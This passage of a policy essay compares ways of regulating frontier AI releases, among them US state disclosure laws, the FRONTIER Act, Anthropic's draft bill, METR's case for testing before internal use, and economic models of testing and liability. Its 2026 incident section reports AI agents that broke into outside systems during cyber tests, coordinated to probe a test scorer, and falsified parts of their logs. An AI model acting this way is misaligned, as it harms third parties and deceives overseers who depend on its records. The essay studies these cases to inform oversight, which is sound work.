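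That reasoning helps the government's case for hosted models. A company that sells access to a model capable of breaking into networks offers a service with effects in the world, and officials could say they are regulating those effects. Publishing the parameters of an open-weight model looks more like publishing source code. So the free-speech argument is probably strongest for open-weight models, which is awkward for supporters of a veto because nobody can undo those releases.

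Courts have sometimes let the government block publication when the danger seemed extreme. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar material.

Whether a veto survives a court challenge may depend on its procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a licensing body must bear the burden of proof, act within a short fixed period and ensure a prompt decision by a court. A review with a 60-day limit and fast access to a judge would be more likely to pass that test than a licensing process with no deadline. But the courts have not settled whether releasing a model is protected speech at all.

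### Disclosure and audit in three states

Laws that require only disclosure avoid most of these problems, although a company could still challenge them for compelling it to speak. California adopted a disclosure law after a stronger bill failed. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden a developer to release a covered model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds more broadly that the strictest versions failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

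SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, makes developers explain how they test. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how it judges whether a model has catastrophic capabilities and what it does about them. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must also publish a report on the model's uses and restrictions and the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* adds that the report must cover how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can therefore comply by disclosing that.

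Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Late amendments made these summaries confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

SB 53 can still affect a release, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If the company commits in its framework not to release a model above some threshold without certain safeguards, releasing one anyway breaks the law. But the company can rewrite the framework first, and then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The fine is also small compared with the money at stake. In the previous section's invented example, a developer stood to earn $2 billion from a dangerous release, and a $1 million fine is 0.05% of that. Most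 of the law's effect has to come from customers, investors, courts and politicians who read what the company publishes.

New York's RAISE Act requires much the same. The governor's amendments brought it close to SB 53, and the two laws now have largely identical scope, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) describe the remaining differences as minor but meaningful in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

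Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law requires an independent audit of a developer's safety practices. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction does. None of the three laws requires a developer to get an official's approval before releasing a model.

The best argument for this approach is that legislators don't yet know enough to write a good pass mark. Ziosi and her co-authors, in their Carnegie report of November 2026, call this an evidence dilemma, because regulating too early may entrench bad policy and waiting too long may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules.

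The Carnegie report is a guide to implementing SB 53, so it is little help in judging whether the law has changed any release. It calls the law a critical first step and says California still needs to strengthen its evaluation system and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the subject. One writer moved to Anthropic, another moved to the state office that receives the incident reports, and one adviser moved to OpenAI.

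Supporters of a binding test object that the developer still chooses the tests and writes up the results. SB 53's principle of "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which itself judged transparency alone insufficient and cited the tobacco industry's distortion of evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that, without robust third-party verification, officials may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Audits like Illinois's would help only partly. Khan points out that a similar audit in OpenAI's blueprint would not check whether a company's public report was complete or its redactions were justified.

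### A narrow power to stop a model

Disclosure alone would also let a company publish a frightening test result and release the model the next day. Two leading developers have asked for more than disclosure. In September 2026 OpenAI called for shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop, which is hard to reconcile with an evaluator that can only make recommendations. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. People who distrust a general veto would need to define any such authority narrowly.

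Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge decide whether to halt a dangerous model. Developers would test their models and publish the results, and independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess them. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, an evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to tell the department, which would then have to go to court.

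The FRONTIER Act would give the decision to the commerce secretary. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill, which the House referred to two committees in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. Its disclosure duties resemble those in the state laws. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed evaluator to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines "adequate" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This judgment about safety goes beyond the compliance audits in Illinois.

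| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The commerce secretary |
| Size of harm | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | The same |
| Source of harm | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without human oversight; or a model evading control |
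| When a court can normally review | Before the model is stopped | After a final order |

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out how an emergency order would work. If the secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April at the latest, unless the secretary had replaced it with a final one. A final order issued on 10 April would last until 9 July, and the secretary could renew it for 90 days at a time after making a new finding. Until the final order was issued, the developer could not bring an ordinary legal challenge, although it could claim that the power itself was unconstitutional. In this example, the model would be off the market for 40 days before a judge could hear a challenge to the evidence.

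That gap is the bill's weak point under *Freedman*, if the courts treat a release as speech. Anthropic's draft does better because the government has to persuade a judge first. But that takes time, and an open-weight model could spread around the world before the judge rules. Anthropic's June framework suggested a compromise in which a provisional measure would take effect at once and expire unless a court upheld it.

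The FRONTIER Act's trigger may also be broader than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the scale in the table. The harm itself therefore does not have to be close. A secretary could argue that any model with a material chance of contributing to a disaster some years away already qualifies. This definition is probably a greater concern for political discretion than the $1 billion figure.

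On the other hand, the bill would limit improvised vetoes. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under the bill, and a developer could sue over an order that bypassed it. Officials might avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as keeping a technology from foreign competitors. Anthropic's draft would bar every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model.

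Anthropic has an obvious interest in that clause, because Washington forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the bill would also cover Anthropic. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. The draft also omits a risk that Anthropic's framework included in June, the automation of research that could make the other dangers worse.

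Sexton complains that under the FRONTIER Act nobody has to decide before a release whether to block it, and the same is true of Anthropic's draft. The government might learn of a danger only once people were using the model. Under the FRONTIER Act an evaluator would report at least every six months, so if a model launched just after one report, the next might not come for nearly six months. The bill reduces this risk by letting the Commerce Department order an extra assessment at any time and by requiring a supplemental report within seven days when an evaluator decides that an earlier finding no longer holds.

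Both bills would also override state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reporting. OpenAI's blueprint has a similar provision, and Khan warns that if Congress displaces the state laws before the federal system works, neither will be operating for a time.

### What opponents expect a veto to do

If dangerous models are rare, a veto will mostly delay harmless ones, because even a good test will produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose developers submit 40 models a year, one of them dangerous, and the review blocks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. It would block about four harmless models a year and at most one dangerous one.

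dangerous models blocked = 1 × 90% = 0.9

harmless models blocked = 39 × 10% = 3.9

About four in five blocked models would be harmless. Officials also have a reason to block too many. If they approve a model that helps someone kill people, the public will know who approved it, but the users who would have benefited from a blocked model may never find out what they missed. Developers who expect this caution may add more safeguards than the danger justifies, which would leave ordinary users somewhat worse off.

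False alarms alone don't defeat the case for a veto. Suppose each mistaken block costs $0.5 billion and, as in the earlier example, the dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe.

cost of mistaken blocks = 3.9 × $0.5 billion = $1.95 billion

expected harm prevented = 0.9 × 1% × $1 trillion = $9 billion

The veto does far more good than harm if the developer would otherwise have released the model. But opponents expect disclosure alone to prevent most of the harm from such a release, because a company that has to publish an alarming result will usually fix the model first. On these figures, the veto stops being worthwhile once disclosure prevents more than about 78% of that harm, because mistaken blocks then do more harm than the veto prevents.

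The figures are invented, but they show where the two sides disagree. Someone who thinks developers almost always hold back a dangerous model after a bad test should prefer disclosure, perhaps with a narrow emergency power, while someone who thinks one developer in three would release it anyway should want the veto. A single release despite published evidence of serious danger would count heavily against the opponents' view, especially if the model were open-weight, because neither a judge nor the commerce secretary could get it back.

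## The case that release is the wrong moment to test

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, argues that a test just before launch may come too late, because a model can harm the public while only its developer has access to it. METR disputes a view common among both supporters and opponents of a veto, who tend to treat release as the point when a model becomes dangerous.

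### How an unreleased model can cause harm

METR notes that carmakers run crash tests, toymakers check for choking hazards, and medical device makers run clinical trials before selling their products. These products mainly endanger buyers, who face no risk until the product goes on sale, so testing before sale is early enough. The same approach would suit AI if most of the risk came from malicious customers or mass adoption. But a developer can endanger outsiders just by possessing a powerful model or using it privately, and METR describes three ways this could happen.

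One risk is theft. If someone steals the model's weights (its parameters), a test of how the public version behaves offers little protection. Theft is also the hardest of the three risks to remove. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by cutting off their access, and stop staff by ending internal use, but a trained model on its servers is still worth stealing, even if it fails a release test. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that a dangerous model still exists after a regulator blocks it, and cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model as a precedent.

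Employees might also misuse a model before its release, for ideological or practical ends. METR thinks society probably doesn't want a few people deciding in secret how to use something so powerful. A release test that follows months of internal use cannot undo what employees have already done with the model.

The model itself may also cause harm. An AI agent, which carries out tasks on a computer by itself, might pursue a goal nobody intended. METR suggests it could sabotage research, copy its weights out of the company or persuade people to help it. Some of this could happen during training, before there is a finished model to test.

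METR recommends that developers forecast what a planned model will be able to do, avoid building one they cannot handle safely, and at a minimum test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also recommends that they secure the weights and monitor how staff and agents use the model. Finally, it says developers should disclose dangerous capabilities and explain how they decide whether to build larger models, and whistleblowers should have stronger protection. METR concedes that disclosure sometimes conflicts with security, because thieves are less likely to look for a model they have never heard of.

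### How a gate could lengthen private use

If METR is right, a binding test could make developers withhold more models and still leave the public exposed. It could even increase the danger by keeping the strongest models private for longer.

Suppose a company's staff start using a new model on 1 March and the company would normally release it on 1 May. A 60-day review that starts on 1 May moves the launch to 30 June and extends the period of private use from about two months to four. If the staff get the next model on 1 June, they spend June using a model two generations ahead of the public's. They can use it to build further models, while customers, academics and most officials have to judge the state of the technology from older ones.

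*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains why outsiders would know so little about internal models. Public use is much more visible to lawmakers than internal use, and it produces warning signs such as user complaints. A company also doesn't need to keep an internal model stable for customers, so the model may change faster and an assessment of it can quickly go out of date.

There is some evidence of a capability gap between internal and public models. The campaign group Secure AI Now says in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* that companies often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them. In *If it's not safe for the public*, a forum post from November 2026, Brinton used a METR chart to compare Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September. He found an average gap of about 5 points on a capability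 index, or 5.4 points if he counted the period when Anthropic had withdrawn its Fable model.

That withdrawal followed the government's export controls in June, so the slightly larger figure fits the prediction that official restrictions widen the gap. But most of the gap existed without any binding restriction on release. Anthropic's preparations for release, or its own caution, probably explain more of it. Brinton would limit developers to publicly released models for their internal research. That would close the gap but also give developers a strong reason to release a model before it was ready.

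Required testing before release would prolong a company's private use of a model less if it ran alongside the company's own tests. Developers also lose sales while they wait, which gives them a reason to fix problems quickly. That incentive weakens as models become more useful for AI research, because a company may then gain more from using a model itself than from selling it.

### The test incidents of 2026

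METR's argument was mostly hypothetical when it appeared. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards, as is usual in a capability evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's technical report describes the internal model as a prototype "not intended for release". Testing required only before release would therefore never have covered the model most responsible for the break-in.

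The incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. In the most serious, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

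Meta's and Google's models also hacked other companies during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors. Fortune (2026) adds that Irregular, an outside testing company, had accidentally given Meta's model internet access. Irregular had also run the tests in which Anthropic's models reached real organisations, and a May test in which Google's Gemini got into three companies, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

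These errors are better evidence of careless testing than of what models do in ordinary internal use. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, so the models at first mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. When they saw evidence that the systems were real, an older model, Opus 4.7, continued its attack, while the newest one stopped. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. The OpenAI incident is stronger evidence for METR's view, because the agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

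The incidents also show how little outsiders may learn about harm before release. By the time of its announcement, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Irregular told Google about the Gemini cases in late July, and Google made sure the three companies knew. Google saw no need to inform the public, since the model had done no damage, and confirmed the cases only in September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them.

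However, the incidents complicate METR's recommendation to test earlier. They all happened during tests, and more early testing would mean more runs with safeguards off, on models whose abilities are less well understood. METR's recommendation to improve internal monitoring and security fits these cases better. None of them involved stolen weights or malicious employees, so they are evidence for only one of METR's three routes to harm.

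### What OpenAI and METR concluded

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Its investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions, and that agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models did not behave as their developer intended) as a failure of security.

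OpenAI had also left out protections it used elsewhere. In later tests, the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could reduce by more than 100-fold the models' tendency to break into infrastructure. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Staff had earlier warnings too. In late May, an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. So better detection would not have been enough without clearer rules about when to stop. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within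 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, so testers cannot always rely on a model's logs.

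The investigation was independent, but OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could redact non-public information. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR accepted no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Its researchers did not examine the company's response or planned fixes, so only OpenAI's own account supports the claim that better monitoring would have caught the agents in time. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether a developer's planned fixes would work.

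### Adding earlier checks

Misuse by the public still begins at release. An amateur who wants help making a pathogen normally cannot get it from a model that only the developer's staff can use. METR accepts this point and calls testing before release likely necessary but insufficient.

Some people would keep release as the main checkpoint. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion article, compares AI companies with drug laboratories, which can experiment with dangerous compounds as long as somebody tests a medicine before it reaches pharmacies. But a compound cannot escape from a laboratory by itself, as an AI model might. American drug regulation also starts well before sale. A company must generally submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration and wait 30 days before first giving an experimental drug to people. The closest equivalent for AI would be a check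 before internal use.

Several proposals would add checks before release. *Certified Safe* would require permission before a large training run, and the Centre for Future Generations wants safety guarantees before development begins. These checks could prevent a dangerous model from being built, but they depend on forecasts, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks the training stage deserves attention. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

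*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) asks companies to test models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals of their own, before using them internally. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal waiting period. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing until the period ended. The developer could continue training during the wait, because a rule that also stopped training would encourage it to submit fewer versions for testing.

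A waiting period would directly slow the company's research, including research on safety, although the proposal allows exceptions for emergencies. Like a release gate, it would not prevent a model from causing harm while the safety tests are still running.

Continuous outside assessment avoids having to choose a single moment to test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's and publish detailed reports at least every three months. METR tried a related approach in February and March 2026, assessing the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them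 highly resistant to being shut down.

METR designed that exercise to run periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model. But any company could withdraw without the public finding out, and METR left out some unflattering claims partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. A legal requirement could remove the option to withdraw.

A developer can add earlier checks and keep the one before release, as OpenAI has done. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The company acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. However, OpenAI sets this policy itself and decides whether its own models pass.

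### Which current rules reach internal use

Most existing rules start to apply when a product reaches the market. According to *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, an analysis by the competition lawyer Huijts, the EU's AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a model reaches the market. China's security assessment applies to services that a company offers to the public.

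California goes further, because SB 53 requires confidential risk summaries that cover internal use. Officials could learn of a danger from these summaries before release, but the developer writes them, and nobody has to approve a model before staff use it.

The voluntary US federal arrangement also centres on release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the June order asked companies to give the government access to models up to 30 days before launch. Neither side has to publish the results or say whether a company took part. A developer's staff may already have been using a model for months before the government gets access.

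Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". The bills in Congress differ on this. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would apply to a model still in development, if officials learned of the danger in time. The review proposed by Gottheimer and Lawler would not have applied to a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

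## How a testing requirement could change what developers release

A test holds a model back only if someone acts on the result. An authority may refuse the release, or the developer may change its plans because of what it learned or because it fears blame. The developer may also alter the model, limit who can use it, skip a market, or get around the test. Each of these responses would have a different observable effect on what companies release and when.

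### A release decision with numbers

Suppose releasing a model would bring a benefit of 100 units (the numbers are invented), all of which goes to the developer. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model does 2,000 units of harm.

value of releasing the model untested = 100 − 10% × 2,000 = −100

Developers might also have a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Of 100 such models, ten would be dangerous and 90 safe. The test would flag eight of the dangerous models and nine of the safe ones. It would clear the other 83, including two dangerous ones. If developers released only the cleared models, the average value would be positive.

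value per model = 83% × 100 − 2% × 2,000 = 43

The test makes society better off by 143 per model, but only if the flagged models stay unreleased. Eight of the 17 flagged models are dangerous, so a flagged model has a 47% chance of being dangerous. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would never release a flagged model, but most developers would bear only a part, h, of the harm, through lawsuits or lost customers.

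withhold after a flag if 47% × h > 100, so if h > about 212

A developer that would bear less than 212 of the 2,000, or roughly a tenth, releases the model whatever the test finds, unless someone else can refuse to allow the release. With no test, a developer would hold the model back only if it would bear more than 1,000, because only then would 10% × h exceed 100.

| Harm the developer would bear | No test | Clear result | Flag |
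|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 212 | Release | Release | Release |
| 212 to 1,000 | Release | Release | Withhold |
| More than 1,000 | Withhold | Release | Withhold |

A clean test result can also reassure a very cautious developer enough to release a model it would otherwise have withheld. A fall in the number of releases is therefore an unreliable sign that testing works.

### Refusal, knowledge and blame

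An authority's refusal makes the most difference when a developer knows that testing flagged a problem and still wants to launch. If refusals are changing what developers release, a company will halt or delay a release on the date of an official decision, and its plans will show that it meant to go ahead. An order that only confirms what the company had already decided is weak evidence of this effect. The threat of refusal may also lead a company to shelve a model it doesn't expect to pass, although its staff might keep using it internally. To detect that effect, outsiders would have to compare the models companies planned with those they submitted.

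New knowledge can change a developer's decision without an order, but only if the developer would not have got it anyway. In the example, a developer has a reason to run the test voluntarily only if it would act on a flag. A mandate could still make a difference, because a test takes money and time, and the developer weighs these against its own gain, not society's. Suppose the developer would bear 300 of the harm.

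expected profit without the test = 100 − 10% × 300 = 70

expected profit with the test = 83% × 100 − 2% × 300 = 77

The developer gains 7 from the test, so it would skip the test if it cost 10, even though the test is worth 143 to society. A requirement could make it run the test, and it would then act on the result out of self-interest. A requirement can also help when a developer wrongly believes that its model is harmless, or when official testers know about threats that the company does not. The best evidence for this route would be a forecast that staff wrote down before the test, a result that contradicted it, and a change of plan soon afterwards.

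Liability and reputation raise h, the harm that the developer expects to bear. Once a bad result is on record, someone harmed by the model can argue that the company knew of the danger and released the model anyway. If the record raises h from 100 to 300, the expected loss from releasing a flagged model rises from 47 to 141, and withholding it becomes the better choice. A company that fears this might prefer not to look for dangers, or not to write down what it finds. A duty to test and keep the results removes that option.

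If developers respond to blame, they should be more cautious when the public or a court can see their test results than when the results stay private. Insurance may also matter. The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles note in the 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. A company without cover has to pay claims itself, up to the limit of its assets. But victims may be unable to trace the harm to a particular model. If they succeeded only one time in ten, even a developer liable for the full 2,000 would expect to pay 200, which is slightly too little to make it withhold the model.

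### Whether testing needs liability as well

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles first found that testing needed liability to work well, and later designed a policy that did not require it. In their original model, from *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the developer chooses how novel to make its algorithm, meaning how far it departs from existing ones. Novelty makes the algorithm more useful but also makes the harm to outsiders more uncertain. The developer can then run a beta test, a release to a small group of users that reveals the harm exactly, before deciding whether to release the algorithm to everyone.

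The developer is only one of the many people the harm affects. Let u be the total benefit of the release, which the developer captures through the price it charges, and let N be the number of other people.

the developer releases if harm per person ≤ u

society gains if harm per person ≤ u / (N + 1)

Suppose a release gives the developer a benefit of 100 and does 5 of harm to each of 100 people, including the developer. The developer has a net gain of 95, while society as a whole has a net loss of 400.

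A regulator that blocks harmful releases after the beta test corrects the developer's decision about whether to release, but not its earlier decision about how novel a model to build. The developer still gives too little weight to harm when it makes that earlier decision, so it builds something riskier than society would want. In Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024), a business school's account of the research, Rebelo says developers would still have an incentive to "swing for the fences".

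Making the developer pay for all the harm would correct every decision in the 2023 model, because the developer would then face the same costs as society. But if liability is limited to the company's revenue, an extreme outcome costs the company no more than a moderately bad one, so the company takes too much risk before the beta test. Guerreiro and colleagues found that combining mandatory testing with this capped liability comes close to the best outcome, without anyone having to approve the release. A developer that knows its algorithm is harmful withdraws it, because it would otherwise lose its revenue. The main drawback is that mandatory testing delays algorithms so similar to existing ones that they need no test. Rebelo suggests letting the regulator exempt those.

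That result depends heavily on the test revealing the harm exactly. In the worked example, the test makes mistakes and the developer's revenue is 100. If the test flags the model, a developer whose liability is capped at its revenue would expect to lose that revenue 47% of the time. Releasing the model would still earn the developer 53 on average, so the capped liability would not prevent the release.

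Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) changed the source of the problem when they rewrote *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In the new version, the developer has already designed its algorithm and no longer chooses how novel to make it. The problem is now that the developer is more optimistic about the harm than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic it is. The beta test reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

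Liability can now fail even without a cap, because an optimistic developer underestimates what it will have to pay. Suppose the developer in the worked example would bear all 2,000 of the harm but thinks the chance of danger is 0.5%, not 10%. After a flag, it would raise its estimate to just under 4%. It would then expect to pay about 77, so it would still release the model to gain 100. A tax on expected harm, charged in advance, would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, so every developer would have a reason to sound more worried than it is.

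The 2025 paper proposes a policy with two stages. The regulator first either allows the release or restricts it to a trial with a set number of users. After a trial, it uses the evidence to decide whether to permit full release or order the developer to withdraw the algorithm. The regulator can make both decisions without knowing what the developer believes. It sets the number of users because a larger trial is more likely to be informative but also does more harm, and an optimistic developer would make the trial too large.

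The team first found approval insufficient and later found that it could achieve the best possible outcome. The result changed because the economists changed their model, not because of new evidence about AI companies. They removed the design choice that approval could not correct and added a disagreement that liability could not correct. A real developer may well build something too risky and also be too optimistic about it. That would be a reason to combine approval with liability, but none of the three versions of the model includes both problems.

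The 2026 version, which had not been peer reviewed, keeps the two stages and shows that they still work when liability is limited. It also gives a real example of a restricted trial, Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a limited group access to its Mythos model in April 2026. This supports the idea that a company might run such a trial, but no regulator required it.

Applying this policy to adversarial testing requires care. The 2025 paper counted red-teaming as "beta testing", while the 2026 paper by Guerreiro and colleagues focuses on trials with ordinary users. A few thousand users might show whether a model spreads falsehoods, but probably none of them will be trying to make a pathogen. The second stage also requires a release that the developer can reverse. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so the regulator would have to decide once, using the evidence it had before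 release.

The model also measures social welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so if the regulator is too pessimistic, the supposedly optimal policy will keep useful AI models off the market. It includes only one developer, which leaves out the pressure of a race between developers. The economists see Europe's bans and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials before full deployment) as close to their policy. That comparison is loose for frontier models, because the EU AI Act does not require a trial or permission before their release.

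### Changing the model or limiting its users

A developer that withholds a model loses all the revenue from it, so it will usually look for a cheaper option. Suppose it can repair a flagged model by adding safeguards, which lower the developer's benefit from 100 to 90 and the chance of harm from 47% to 2%. The developer does better by repairing the model than by releasing it unchanged if the repair reduces its own expected harm by more than 10.

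repair if (47% − 2%) × h > 10, so if h > about 22

A developer that bears just over 1% of the harm would make this repair, but it would withhold the model only if it bore more than 10%. If safeguards of this quality are available, testing should lead to many more repaired models than withheld ones. Repair is also better for society, since the repaired model is worth 50 and a withheld one is worth nothing.

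A repair can satisfy the developer but leave too much risk for everyone else. If the safeguards cut the chance of harm only to 20%, a developer that bears 100 of the harm would still expect to earn 70 from release, while society would expect to lose 310. The company could truthfully announce that it had found a problem and reduced it by more than half. A second test after the repair therefore matters as much as the first.

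If a developer repairs a model after testing, the version the public receives should differ from the one testers first attacked. It might resist jailbreaks for longer, for example, or block a request that the earlier version answered. The extra work and retesting might also delay the launch. If a test report describes only the final version, outsiders can't tell whether the test improved the model or confirmed that it was already acceptable.

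If a developer reduces or blocks a dangerous capability, the public version of the model should do worse than the unrestricted one on dangerous tasks and about equally well on others. If it also does worse on ordinary biology or routine software repairs, the developer has restricted more than it needed to. The timing of the test limits which methods of restriction are practical. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after training can add a classifier within days, but filtering the training data would usually mean training the model again. A late test is therefore more likely to change the training data for the next model than for the one being tested.

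Restricting access to a model lets a developer keep some of the revenue while limiting who can misuse it. If developers respond to testing this way, vetted users should get a capability before everyone else does. If test results drive the restriction, access should widen after the safeguards improve and later tests confirm the improvement. If access instead widens when a rival launches a similar product, or when the company has enough computers to serve more customers, the test was probably not the main reason for the restriction. Companies also restrict early access to get feedback from a few large customers, so a vetted group is weak evidence that testing changed the release unless the test results behind the decision are known.

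### Leaving out one market

A testing rule usually covers one country or group of countries, and a developer may decide not to release there. Suppose a market provides 20 of the developer's total benefit of 100. The developer would comply if testing cost 5 and stay away if it cost 25. It might also avoid a cheap test if it feared that a bad result would damage its sales elsewhere. But if maintaining two versions is expensive, the developer may apply the strictest market's requirements everywhere, and users in countries with no testing rule will also get the safer model.

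When a developer withholds a model from one market, residents there are protected from some harms much better than from others. Withholding it may reduce fraud by local users, but it does little about a pathogen that someone makes abroad. Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) concluded that national regulators could handle purely local harms on their own, while harms that cross borders generally require countries to cooperate. So if a developer skips a market because of a test for catastrophic risks, residents there lose access to the model and may remain exposed to most of the danger.

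Comparing two models from the same company would help separate the effect of testing from other causes of a late European launch, such as privacy law. Suppose the testing rule covers the company's large model but not its smaller one, and both raise the same privacy issues. If only the large model launches late, testing becomes a more plausible explanation. If both launch late, the cause is probably something else.

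### Getting round the test

A developer can satisfy a testing requirement with a test that is unlikely to find anything, and the public might trust the result. In the worked example, if the test caught only half of the dangerous models and everything else stayed the same, releasing the cleared models would be worth −14 on average instead of 43.

Interviews with testers suggest how this can happen without anyone deciding to cheat. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI systems or did closely related work. They included company staff, contractors and university researchers. *Organization Matters* describes red-teaming as "the last pass", a final check on a nearly finished product. Eleven interviewees described testing that began after the software was complete, and in four cases it came just before public release.

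By that stage, a serious flaw is expensive to fix. One tester described how his team disabled sensors connected to an AI system for predicting the weather. The team defending the system could not fix the flaw, which was in its basic design, and managers ordered the attacks to stop. Another tester said that by the fifth day of an exercise, his boss was hinting that the defenders should win. These accounts suggest that when testing comes late, companies will fix small problems and put pressure on testers who find large ones.

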